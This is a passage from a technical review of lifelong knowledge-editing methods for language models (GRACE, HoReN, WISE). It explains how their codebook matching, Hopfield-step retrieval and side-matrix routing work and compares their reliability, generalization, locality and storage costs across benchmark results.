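The reworded question now gets the wrong architect because it is 1.5 from the first key and only 1.0 from the second. A codebook can therefore lose an edit even though the model's weights never change, but only if that edit shares an entry with another.

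### The original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues first edited a 60-million-parameter T5 model trained for question answering. They made 1,000 edits, using 200 ZsRE questions with five wordings each, and set the starting radius to 0.5. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Test retention is the edited model's score on 1,000 questions from its original test data.

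They also edited GPT2-XL to correct 238 short biographies that GPT-3 had written. Each of the 1,392 edits used the biography up to a false sentence as the prompt and the matching sentence from Wikipedia as the target. For this task, they measured perplexity on the edits and on ordinary web text.

| Method | T5, test questions (F1) | T5, edits (F1) | GPT2-XL, web text (perplexity) | GPT2-XL, edits (perplexity) |
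|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.72 | 0.31 | 16.0 | 132.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1,449.3 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with periodic retraining | 0.27 | 0.99 | 2,394.3 | 35.3 |
| ROME | not tested | not tested | 30.3 | 103.8 |
| Soft-attention memory | 0.25 | 0.27 | 25.5 | 79.3 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 15.8 | 7.1 |

GRACE kept nearly all of its edits on T5 and lost little of the model's original performance. Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on all earlier edits scored even higher on the edits, at 0.99. T5's own weights could therefore store these corrections, but this fine-tuning ruined the model's answers to the original test questions.

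The T5 codebook ended with 137 keys, fewer than the number of questions. Either some questions with the same answer shared an entry, or the model already answered some questions correctly and needed no entry for them. On GPT2-XL, GRACE needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits, because almost every target sentence was different and entries with different answers can't merge.

The ROME comparison is less informative because ROME might have done better at its usual depth. Hartvigsen and colleagues had every editor change layer 36 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, whereas causal tracing by Meng and colleagues had pointed to layers around the 15th.

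The soft-attention memory is a better test of why GRACE works. Like GRACE, it freezes the original weights, but it replaces the codebook with 50 trainable vectors, which a small network blends for each input. Every edit trains the same vectors and the same network. On T5, this memory scored 0.27 on the edits, below the unedited model's 0.31. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that adding more vectors did not help in early experiments. Freezing the original weights is therefore not enough to preserve edits, because edits can also interfere with one another inside a side memory.

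GRACE preserved old behavior less well in a third experiment. The researchers trained BERT, a text classifier, to sort US Supreme Court opinions by topic, then corrected its errors on later cases. After 381 edits, accuracy on the edited cases had risen from 0.55 to 0.82, but accuracy on the original test set had fallen from 0.99 to 0.81. Since the weights had not changed, the codebook must have matched opinions that needed no correction.

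### Why the edits last

Suppose a user repeats an edited prompt after 10,000 more edits. The layers below the codebook have not changed, so the prompt produces the same activation as before. If the edit has its own entry, that activation equals the entry's key, so the distance between them is zero and the codebook returns the stored value. The layers above have not changed either, so they turn the value into the same answer.

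This argument holds whether the wrapped matrix stores almost no facts or is completely full, so GRACE's retention is not evidence about how many facts weights can hold.

Later tests fit this explanation, even where GRACE did badly. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) tested GRACE on several models with up to 10,000 ZsRE edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, its reliability was 1.00 after both 100 and 10,000 edits. On SEA-LION, a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 0.46 after 100 edits and 0.43 after 10,000. Most of the failures on SEA-LION were already present after 100 edits, which suggests that the stored values never produced the right answers.

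Long answers are an exception that the argument does not explain. In the WISE experiments, Wang and colleagues used GRACE to correct passages in LLaMA-2-7B. Perplexity on the corrections was 2.2 after one edit, 8.7 after ten and 9.3 after 600. They suggest that a single vector has too few trainable numbers to encode a long text. That could explain why perplexity was high, but not why it rose between the first edit and the tenth. It changed little between ten and 600 edits, so the gradual filling of the codebook is probably not the cause.

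The guarantee also covers only the exact prompt. Any text placed before the question can change the activation at the question's last token, and GRACE may then find no matching entry in the codebook. This may partly explain why GRACE did so badly in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who added task instructions to the prompt.

Storage grows with the number of entries. On LLaMA-2-7B, a key and its value contain about 15,000 numbers in total, so about 3,000 entries take up as much space as W. The lookup also takes time. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that T5 ran 1.32 times slower with a codebook, a factor that stayed constant up to about 4,500 keys. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Fang and colleagues measured 100 milliseconds per query for GRACE and 30 for a model with edited weights.

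In return, an operator can read the list of edits, see which prompts use an entry, and delete it without affecting the model.

### Evidence that GRACE generalizes

Hartvigsen and colleagues also tested whether corrections carried over to other wordings of the same question. They took 1,000 ZsRE questions with ten wordings each and randomly split the wordings into 5,000 possible edits and 5,000 held-out prompts. They then made 3,000 edits to T5 and scored it on the held-out prompts after each edit.

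The held-out score rose steadily when GRACE edited the middle blocks of T5's encoder, the part of the model that reads the question. Larger starting radii gave better results. At block 6, near the end of the encoder, small radii gave no generalization. In a separate run of 1,000 inputs with a starting radius of only 0.1, about 60% of the held-out prompts eventually fell inside some entry's radius, and the model answered most of those correctly. That codebook had 547 entries.

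This is generalization to unseen wordings, but the test was fairly easy. Since the split was random, a typical question had about five of its ten wordings among the possible edits. A held-out wording could match any of those, and the expand rule could widen an entry each time another wording arrived. A user who corrects a fact once gives the editor only one wording to match against.

### Later tests on larger models

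Three later papers tested GRACE on ZsRE, using one prompt per fact for the edit and a rephrased prompt for scoring. They used decoder-only models, the GPT-style design in which each token can attend only to earlier tokens. The third set of results comes from *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Model | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
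| Wang and colleagues (WISE) | LLaMA-2-7B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| | | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| | | 3,000 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Fang and colleagues (HoReN) | LLaMA-3-8B | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| | | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (MEMOIR) | LLaMA-3-8B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| | | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
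| | | 7,000 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| | | 15,000 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

All three found near-perfect reliability and locality, but they disagree about generalization. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, one group measured 0.02 and another 0.37.

The choice of layer probably does not explain this. Fang and colleagues placed the codebook at layer 29 of 32. The MEMOIR paper gives no layer for GRACE, but the WISE experiments used layer 27 on LLaMA-2-7B and still produced only 0.08.

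The radius is not a convincing explanation either. Fang and colleagues used a starting radius of 1, while MEMOIR reports the best result from radii of 1, 3 and 10. Reporting the best of three could raise the score somewhat, but WISE found low generalization at 1, 3, 10 and 500.

The choice of token doesn't explain the gap either. The WISE group, the MEMOIR group, and Fang and colleagues all replaced only the last token. When Fang and colleagues built the keys from an average over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens, generalization on LLaMA-3.1-8B was 0.07, compared with 0.05 in their main test.

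The most likely cause is the scoring. Fang and colleagues let the model generate its own answer and compared it with the target token by token. If the target is "South America" and the model begins "Berkner Island is", it scores zero. Under teacher forcing, the model is given "South" and can easily guess "America" without knowing anything about the edit, which earns half the credit. An unedited model could therefore score close to zero when it generates its own answer and above 0.3 under teacher forcing.

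In the WISE results, GRACE's generalization score after one edit was 0.36, the same as the unedited LLaMA-2-7B baseline on the edits. The rephrased prompts may not have matched any codebook entry, in which case the model would have given its original answers.

The MEMOIR results give indirect evidence for a similar baseline. DEFER had a reliability of 0.40 and a locality of 1.00 on Mistral-7B after 1,000 edits. WISE reports 0.39 for unedited Mistral, so DEFER seems to have had almost no effect. On LLaMA-3-8B its reliability was 0.31, again with perfect locality. If that is also roughly the unedited score, GRACE's 0.28 to 0.37 on rephrased prompts shows little or no generalization. The 0.46 after a single edit may include some real matches, since the only entry still had its full starting radius.

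The MEMOIR paper also lists a generalization score of 0.02 for GRACE on Mistral-7B, copied from the WISE paper. The LLaMA-3 results come from MEMOIR's own tests, so the difference between the two models may be due to different test procedures.

In the WISE experiments, GRACE's generalization fell from 0.36 after one edit to 0.16 after ten and 0.08 after 1,000. Wang and colleagues argue that the radii shrink as edits accumulate, so rephrased prompts miss the codebook. But a prompt that misses should get the original model's answer, so misses alone should leave the score near 0.36. The lower score suggests that some rephrased prompts matched the wrong entry, as the question at 1.5 did in the example above. Such matches are plausible because ZsRE questions often share a form and differ only in their subject. They are less likely for the locality questions, which come from another data set and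 look different. A change in scoring between the runs could also explain the drop. Counting how many rephrased prompts hit a wrong entry would show whether wrong matches caused it.

Fang and colleagues describe GRACE's weakness as one of geometry rather than capacity. Their results support this, because the codebook accepted 10,000 entries and generalized about as poorly after 100 edits as at the end.

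### The radius trade-off

A larger radius should help rephrased prompts match a key, but it also lets in prompts unrelated to the edit. Suppose four rephrasings lie at distances of 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 from the key, and four unrelated prompts lie at 1.5, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9.

| Radius | Rephrasings matched | Unrelated prompts left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
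| 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

No radius works for all eight, because one unrelated prompt is closer to the key than two of the rephrasings are. If every rephrasing were closer than every unrelated prompt, some radius would give perfect generalization and locality.

The T5 experiments show the same pattern. As Hartvigsen and colleagues increased the starting radius, the codebook shrank and scores on held-out wordings rose, but the model retained less of its original test performance and fewer earlier edits. The split rule gives only partial protection because it shrinks an entry only when a conflicting edit arrives. GRACE keeps no record of prompts that the model already answered correctly, so nothing stops an entry from covering them. This is probably what happened with the court opinions.

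The split rule also explains why even a starting radius of 500 failed on LLaMA-2-7B. The first entry covers almost every prompt until an edit with a different answer arrives. GRACE then cuts both radii to half the distance between the two keys, so the starting radius no longer matters. A rephrasing now matches only if it falls within the new radius of its own key. That radius can be very small when the codebook contains many similar questions.

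Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the activations themselves, arguing that the last token in a decoder-only model represents a prompt's meaning poorly, whereas an encoder such as T5's represents it well. Their explanation fits the better results on T5, although those tests also used several edited wordings per question.

*Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) supports their view with measurements on a different task. It compares last-token activations in CodeLlama, a model for writing programs. The distances from an edited request to its rephrasings overlapped heavily with the distances to unrelated requests, so no fixed radius could separate the two kinds of request. Generalizing better then requires a different way of comparing prompts, such as HoReN's use of the angle between activations.

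## HoReN: a codebook with a different matching rule

HoReN (Hopfield Retrieval with Normalized representations) is a codebook editor that Fang and colleagues introduced in May 2026. Like GRACE, it freezes the model, wraps a single layer and keeps a list of keys and values. The main difference is how it matches a prompt to an entry. HoReN first moves the prompt's activation slightly toward the keys it most resembles, then matches it to a key by angle, whereas GRACE matches by distance.

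### From distance to angle

To build a key, HoReN averages the activations entering the wrapped layer over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens (50% on LLaMA-3-8B) and scales the average to unit length. It computes a query from each later prompt in the same way. Because both vectors have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

HoReN picks the key with the highest cosine similarity and accepts the match if that similarity is above a threshold c. All entries share this threshold, which is 0.80 for LLaMA-3-8B, 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B. After a match, the layer adds the stored value to its usual output at the last token, whereas GRACE replaces that output. If there is no match, the model runs unchanged.

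Suppose a key is (3, 4) before rescaling, a rephrased prompt gives (6, 8) and an unrelated prompt gives (3, 0). The rephrased prompt is at a distance of 5 from the key and the unrelated prompt is at 4, so GRACE can't accept the first without also accepting the second. Their cosine similarities to the key are 1.0 and 0.6, so any threshold between those values separates them. Fang and colleagues argue that in real MLP activations, the direction identifies the fact and the length mostly reflects how strongly a particular wording activates the layer.

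HoReN gives a new edit its own entry if the edit matches no existing key. If the edit matches a key with the same answer, HoReN keeps the key and trains the existing value further on the new prompt. If it matches a key with a different answer, HoReN adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged, so there are no radii to widen or split. A new key takes over any prompts that are closer to it than to the old key, so Fang and colleagues are not quite right when they write that new entries do not move existing decision boundaries.

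### One step of a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns. Given a noisy or partial version of one, called the query, it adjusts the query repeatedly until it stops changing, ideally at the original pattern. The classical network keeps all its patterns in one matrix of connections. With d units, it can hold only about 0.138d patterns, even if small errors are acceptable, according to *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020). The paper's own version works with continuous values and keeps the patterns themselves in a list, as a codebook does. Each update replaces the query with an average of the stored patterns, weighted by their similarity to the query. Transformers use the same formula for attention.

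HoReN treats its keys as the stored patterns and takes one cautious step. It first gives each key kᵢ a weight that depends on its cosine with the query q:

pᵢ = exp(β kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·q)

It then forms the weighted average Σ pᵢkᵢ and rescales it to length 1. Calling the result m, the new query is

q′ = (1 − γ)q + γm, rescaled to length 1

The constant β sets how strongly the weights favor the nearest keys, and γ sets how far the query moves. Fang and colleagues use β = 20 and γ = 0.1 for every model.

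Suppose a rephrased question has a cosine of 0.78 with the right key k, just below LLaMA-3-8B's threshold of 0.80. If all the weight falls on that key, then m = k, and the new query is 0.9q + 0.1k before rescaling. Its dot product with k is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 = 0.802. Its length is √(0.81 + 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.78) = 0.98. The new cosine is 0.802 / 0.98, or about 0.82, so the question now matches.

In practice the other keys also get some weight. If each of them has a cosine of 0.40 with the query, the right key gets about 2,000 times the weight of any other. Its share of the total weight is then two-thirds in a codebook of 1,000 entries, but only 4% in one of 50,000. With β fixed, the step could become less selective as the codebook grows.

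The step brings an unrelated query only slightly closer to any one key, because it pulls the query toward an average of many keys, which doesn't point at any one of them. If all the keys have a cosine of 0.40 with one another and with the query, the step raises the query's cosine with each key only to about 0.44. Fang and colleagues say that the step barely moves such a query because the query is about equally far from every key and the weights are nearly uniform. But HoReN rescales the average to length 1, so the pull is just as strong when the weights are spread evenly.

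### Why HoReN stops after one step and stores the original keys

Repeating the step would eventually make the codebook match prompts unrelated to any edit. If a query starts at a cosine of 0.40 with its nearest key, and all the weight is on that key, the cosine passes 0.80 on the seventh step and the codebook would then treat the query as a rephrasing.

Fang and colleagues prove that the standard update, without damping or rescaling, always converges to a weighted average of the stored keys. Ramsauer and colleagues show that this end point can lie near a single pattern, the average of a group of similar patterns, or the average of all of them. Convergence alone doesn't guarantee a false match, because an average may still fall below the threshold for every key. More direct evidence comes from the experiments on LLaMA-3.1-8B, where locality was about 0.95 with two steps, 0.6 with four and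 0.07 with eight or more. Generalization was highest with between one and four steps, so extra steps reduced locality with little benefit.

HoReN uses the refined query only for matching. When it adds an entry, it stores the unrefined query as the key. Storing the refined query would put each new key closer to the existing ones. For example, an edit with a cosine of 0.70 to an older key would be stored with a cosine of about 0.75 if that key got all the weight. Later edits would move toward keys that had themselves moved, and the angles between entries would gradually shrink.

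When an edited prompt is repeated exactly, HoReN finds the right entry after any number of later edits, as GRACE does, unless another key is almost identical. The repeated prompt's query starts at its own key, and with γ = 0.1, one step can turn it by at most 6.4 degrees, whatever the other keys are. Its cosine with that key therefore stays above 0.99.

### Which change made the difference

To separate the effects, Fang and colleagues compared matching rules on LLaMA-3.1-8B with ZsRE edits. All the versions averaged the same 60% of tokens.

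| Matching rule | Generalization, 100 edits | Generalization, 500 edits | Generalization, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, as in GRACE | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Unit-length vectors | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Unit-length vectors and Hopfield step (HoReN) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Hopfield step without unit length | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

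After 1,000 edits, unit-length vectors raised generalization from 0.07 to 0.33, and adding the Hopfield step raised it to 0.93. The step works only with unit-length vectors. Without them, long activations produce very large dot products, and the update moves unrelated prompts onto stored keys.

The jump from 0.33 to 0.93 is surprisingly large for such a small movement. LLaMA-3.1-8B's threshold of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, and the step turns a query by at most 6.4 degrees. Any rephrasing that matches only because of the step must therefore already have had a cosine of at least 0.78 with the key it matches. A plain cosine lookup with a threshold slightly below 0.78 would have accepted the same rephrasings, provided the right key was already the nearest, but it might also have accepted more unrelated prompts. The ablation kept the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show how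 much of the gain is specific to the Hopfield step and how much a looser threshold would also produce.

Fang and colleagues also say the step steers rephrasings away from wrong keys. But when nearly all the weight falls on one key, the step only brings the query closer to the key that was already nearest, so it can't correct a wrong match, though it can push a correct one over the threshold.

The choice of tokens to average also matters. With both other changes in place, averaging only the last 10% to 30% of the tokens gave generalization of 0.47 to 0.67 after 1,000 edits. Averaging 80% or more lowered locality to between 0.74 and 0.84, because unrelated questions often open with similar words. Averaging 50% to 70% worked well.

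### A failure of matching, with one exception

The ablation changed only the comparison rule and kept the frozen model, the wrapped layer and the kind of value the same. Reliability was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the first three rules, so each of those versions had stored usable corrections. Changing the rule was enough to match most of the rephrased questions to those corrections. The earlier codebook therefore generalized poorly on this model because of how it matched questions, not because it failed to store corrections.

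Giving each entry more parameters had no comparable effect. When Fang and colleagues replaced each value vector with a LoRA adapter, which used eight times as many parameters, generalization after 1,000 edits remained 0.93.

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) reached a similar diagnosis by a different method in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*. They found that prompts that share words can be closer together than prompts that share a meaning. For the edit "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the unrelated prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" is often closer than the rewording "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Across 500 sets of CounterFact prompts, the unrelated prompt was closer than the rewording in 11% of cases on Llama-2-7B and 46% on T5-small.

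Their editor, PENME, adds a small network that moves rewordings closer to each edit and unrelated prompts farther away before the codebook compares them. This cut the two figures to 0% and 6.4%. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, PENME scored 0.91 on generalization and 0.87 on locality, compared with 0.002 and 0.997 for GRACE. Unlike GRACE and HoReN, it needs rewordings and unrelated prompts for training. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 other facts and then froze it, generalization was 0.82, which suggests that much of what it learned carried over to new edits.

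GRACE also has failures that matching does not explain. Its low reliability on SEA-LION probably came from the stored values, and its reliability on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was only 0.60 after 10,000 ZsRE edits. With its codebook at the same layers as GRACE's, HoReN scored 1.00 on SEA-LION and 0.99 on GPT-OSS-20B. HoReN adds its values to the layer's output, whereas GRACE replaces that output, and it trains them with a different optimizer. Either difference could account for the improvement.

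### Up to 50,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested HoReN on five models with 10,000 sequential ZsRE edits.

| Model | HoReN reliability | HoReN generalization | HoReN locality | GRACE generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| SEA-LION-32B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
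| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

GPT-OSS-20B is the outlier. Its generalization was already only 0.69 after 2,000 edits, so the length of the run is not the main cause of its weaker result. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Fang and colleagues therefore put the codebook on an attention layer, and they attribute the weaker result to that choice. Their explanation fits the idea that MLP activations identify facts especially well. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other models in its training and design, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

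In a longer test, HoReN applied 50,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B in one continuous run, drawing them from a pool of 75,658 ZsRE-style questions. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generalization above 0.91, so spreading the weights over more keys did little harm to performance on rephrased questions. Locality fell from 1.00 to just over 0.89.

Since the model's weights never change, every loss of locality comes from a prompt that wrongly matched an entry. Such matches become more likely as the codebook fills, because each new key adds a region in which prompts will match it. This form of crowding concerns how well the keys can be told apart, not whether there is room to store them. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of random patterns their network can distinguish grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors. But questions that share most of their words are much closer together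 than random patterns, so this result is weak evidence that the keys for real prompts can be told apart.

Rizwan and colleagues point out that ZsRE is also a mild test of false matches, because its locality questions are unrelated to the edits. On WikiBigEdit, where the locality questions share subjects with the edits, HoReN's locality was only about 0.65 after 1,000 edits.

A high cosine similarity does not guarantee that two questions have the same answer. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of related questions that each have several plausible answers, and found that questions with similar activations can have very different distributions of answers.

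### What the codebook costs

Fang and colleagues report that HoReN stores about 4.08 million parameters per 1,000 edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B. WISE's copied matrix takes a fixed 58.72 million. By these figures, HoReN needs less storage than WISE until roughly 14,000 to 15,000 edits.

The 4.08 million includes only the values. Each value has 4,096 entries, so 1,000 of them contain about 4.1 million numbers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the keys, which they say would roughly double the total. They describe the omission as GRACE's convention, but Hartvigsen and colleagues did count the keys. Their T5 codebook contained 210,569 numbers, about two-thirds of them in keys.

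Doubling is also an underestimate if the keys are as long as the vectors that enter the wrapped matrix. HoReN wraps the second matrix of the MLP, and in the 8-billion-parameter model that matrix takes inputs with 14,336 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A key would then be 3.5 times as long as a value.

| What the count includes | Numbers per 1,000 edits | Edits at which HoReN becomes larger than WISE |
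|---|---|---|
| Values only | 4.1 million | about 14,300 |
| Values and keys of equal length | 8.2 million | about 7,200 |
| Values and keys with 14,336 entries | 18.4 million | about 3,200 |

With full-length keys, 50,000 entries would contain about 920 million numbers, more than a tenth as many as the model itself. Fang and colleagues suggest compressing them by storing the keys at lower precision and merging similar edits. Neither would remove the basic trade-off, which is that HoReN avoids overwriting old edits by adding storage for almost every new one.

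HoReN's lookup slows queries, as GRACE's does. On SEA-LION, a query took 330 milliseconds with either HoReN or GRACE and 90 milliseconds with edited weights. HoReN made edits comparatively quickly, taking 1.7 seconds per edit on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4.9 seconds on SEA-LION, where the weight editor AlphaEdit took 22.8 seconds.

### Where the matching rule falls short

Fang and colleagues concede that HoReN works best on prompts like those in ZsRE, which name one subject and ask for one property. Longer prompts with several names, dates or qualifiers add more unrelated material to the average. A long instruction before the question would have the same effect, because some of its tokens could fall within the last 60% of the prompt. Fang and colleagues suggest choosing tokens by sentence structure or giving each edit several keys.

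Long answers are difficult too. Answers in the UnKE data set run to several sentences, and the score measures word overlap between the model's answer and the target. On the original questions, HoReN scored 0.58 after 10 edits, 0.46 after 100 and 0.40 after 500. An editor designed for this data set fell from 0.45 to 0.22 over the same range. The scores at 10, 100 and 500 edits cover different numbers of passages, so HoReN's decline may partly reflect harder passages later in the list rather than forgetting.

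Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof about repeated steps also leaves a gap. It covers the standard update run to convergence, but HoReN takes a single damped and rescaled step. They have no bound on how often that step sends a prompt to the wrong entry.

HoReN also treats every edit as independent and selects at most one entry per prompt. If one edit changes who runs a company and another changes where that person was born, answering a question about the birthplace of the company's head requires both edits. The codebook can supply only one, and only if the question matches that edit's key.

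## WISE: a trained copy of one weight matrix

GRACE and HoReN store nearly every edit in its own entry. WISE, from Wang and colleagues, instead trains all its edits into a copy of one weight matrix, and a router sends each prompt through either the copy or the original. The edits therefore share weights, as in ROME and MEMIT, but the original weights stay frozen, as in GRACE. This combination makes it possible to see how much of a side memory's advantage comes from leaving the original weights unchanged.

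### The "impossible triangle"

Wang and colleagues started from the observation that none of the earlier one-at-a-time editors they tested achieved reliability, generalization and locality together over a long series of edits. They called this an "impossible triangle". After 100 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, for example, fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to important weights scored 0.83 for reliability and 0.74 for generalization, but only 0.08 for locality. GRACE had nearly perfect reliability and locality but generalized poorly.

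The WISE paper borrows two terms from psychology, calling a model's parameters its long-term memory and the activations it produces while reading a prompt its working memory. The paper argues that edits to long-term memory generalize because the model uses the changed weights for every wording of a question, but that the new facts conflict with old ones. It argues that edits to working memory, such as GRACE's replaced activations, avoid this conflict but only work for particular prompts. WISE's second matrix is meant to be a "mid-term memory" with the strengths of both.

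The triangle describes a handful of editors and is not a theorem. Later results also weaken the explanation for it, because where an editor stores its facts doesn't determine which of the three scores will suffer. HoReN also works on activations, yet it generalizes well because it has a better matching rule. Recursive least squares writes to the original parameters and still keeps most of its edits.

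### How the router chooses a matrix

WISE copies one layer's second MLP matrix, W, and trains only the copy, W′. On LLaMA-2-7B the default is layer 27 of 32. Nearby layers also work, but when Wang and colleagues tried the first two layers and the last one, locality fell as low as 0.096.

The router has no list of stored prompts. For a prompt x that produces the key k at this layer, it computes

Δ(x) = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

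The score Δ(x) is the distance between the outputs of the two matrices. If it is above a threshold ε, the model uses W′. Otherwise the model uses W, and its answer is the same as before editing.

At the start W′ equals W and every score is zero, so training has to raise the scores of edited prompts and keep the others low. For each edit, WISE takes the edited prompt xₑ and an unrelated text xᵢ and adds a margin loss to the usual loss for producing the new answer:

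max(0, Δ(xᵢ) − α) + max(0, β − Δ(xₑ)) + max(0, γ − (Δ(xₑ) − Δ(xᵢ)))

Wang and colleagues set α = 5, β = 20 and γ = 10. Suppose the edited prompt scores 18 and the unrelated text scores 6. The unrelated text is 1 above its maximum of 5, the edited prompt is 2 below its minimum of 20, and the gap of 12 exceeds the required 10, so the loss is 3. With these settings the last term adds no new requirement, because meeting the other two already guarantees a gap of at least 15.

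The threshold ε is the lowest score that any edited prompt had when WISE finished training that edit. If three edits end at 25, 22 and 9, the threshold is 9, and an unrelated prompt that scores 10 will go to the side matrix. One badly trained edit therefore lowers the threshold for all prompts. WISE also records each score only once, although later edits change W′. An old edit's score can then drift below the threshold, in which case the model gives its original answer.

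During training, WISE also places short random texts generated by the model before each edit's prompt. Without these prefixes, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.15 lower and generalization was 0.17 lower. Wang and colleagues used the same prefixes for the other editors in their comparison.

### Random masks and merging

To reduce conflicts inside W′, WISE divides the edits into k groups, or shards, and trains each shard in a separate copy. A random mask limits each shard's changes to a fraction ρ of the entries in its copy. WISE then merges the copies into one side matrix.

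If the masks are independent, any two of them share a fraction ρ² of the entries on average, and all k share ρᵏ. By default, WISE uses two shards, each with a mask covering 20% of the entries. In LLaMA-2-7B, where the matrix has about 45 million entries, each mask covers 9 million and the two share 4%, or 1.8 million. Together they cover 36%, so the other 64% of the matrix doesn't change in that round of edits.

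Two shards can change a shared entry differently. WISE combines the changes with an existing method called Ties-Merge, which discards small changes, chooses one sign for each entry and averages only the changes that have that sign. If the changes are +0.3 and −0.1 and the chosen sign is positive, the merged change is +0.3. In a test with two shards of 50 edits, reliability was 0.85 with Ties-Merge and 0.63 with plain averaging.

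Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to conflicting signs in the shared entries. But at the default settings only 4% of entries are shared, and about half of those would agree in sign by chance. Plain averaging also halves every change that only one shard made, which may contribute more to the gap than the sign conflicts do.

Merging shards with different masks can change their outputs, because a key normally multiplies entries from both masks. Wang and colleagues' claim that such shards will not conflict therefore holds only for the entries themselves. For example, a memory might have two weights, both starting at 0, with one shard allowed to change only the first weight and the other only the second. The first shard stores the value 1 for key (1, 1) with weights (1, 0), and the second stores the value 4 for key (1, 2) with weights (0, 2). Each copy is correct by itself, but the merged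 weights (1, 2) return 3 and 5. The memory had room for both facts, since weights (−2, 3) return 1 and 4.

Experiments with masks that share no entries are consistent with this. After 1,000 edits, reliability was 0.64 with five such masks of 20% each and 0.73 with five random masks that overlapped, so separating the shards' parameters did not stop their facts from interfering with one another. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared entries act as "anchors" that help the shards combine.

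By default, Wang and colleagues use WISE-Merge, which has a single merged side matrix. WISE-Retrieve keeps several side matrices and sends each prompt to the one with the highest score, if that score is above the threshold.

### Results from 1 to 15,000 edits

*Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) extended the ZsRE comparison on LLaMA-2-7B to 5,000 edits. In this table, the scores up to 1,000 edits come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Xu and colleagues.

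| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Unlike GRACE, WISE does almost as well on rephrased questions as on the edited ones. A rephrased question only has to score above the threshold for W′ to process it as the model would process any other text.

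A whole matrix also stores long texts better than a single vector does. After 600 corrected passages, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on the corrections was 3.1 with WISE, about a third of its perplexity with GRACE. In another test, Wang and colleagues edited GPT-J with GPT-4-written passages on 75 subjects that had emerged since its training, then scored it on the matching Wikipedia text. The model scored 0.37 with WISE, 0.28 with GRACE and 0.21 unedited.

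But WISE loses edits steadily. After 5,000 edits, its reliability on LLaMA-2-7B had fallen to 0.54, which is 0.18 above the unedited model's score of 0.36 on the same questions. Tests on newer models show the same trend.

| Source | Model | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (MEMOIR) | LLaMA-3-8B | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
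| | | 7,000 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| | | 15,000 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Fang and colleagues (HoReN) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| | | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| | | 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SEA-LION-32B | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| | | 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| | | 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
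| | GPT-OSS-20B | 2,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| | | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

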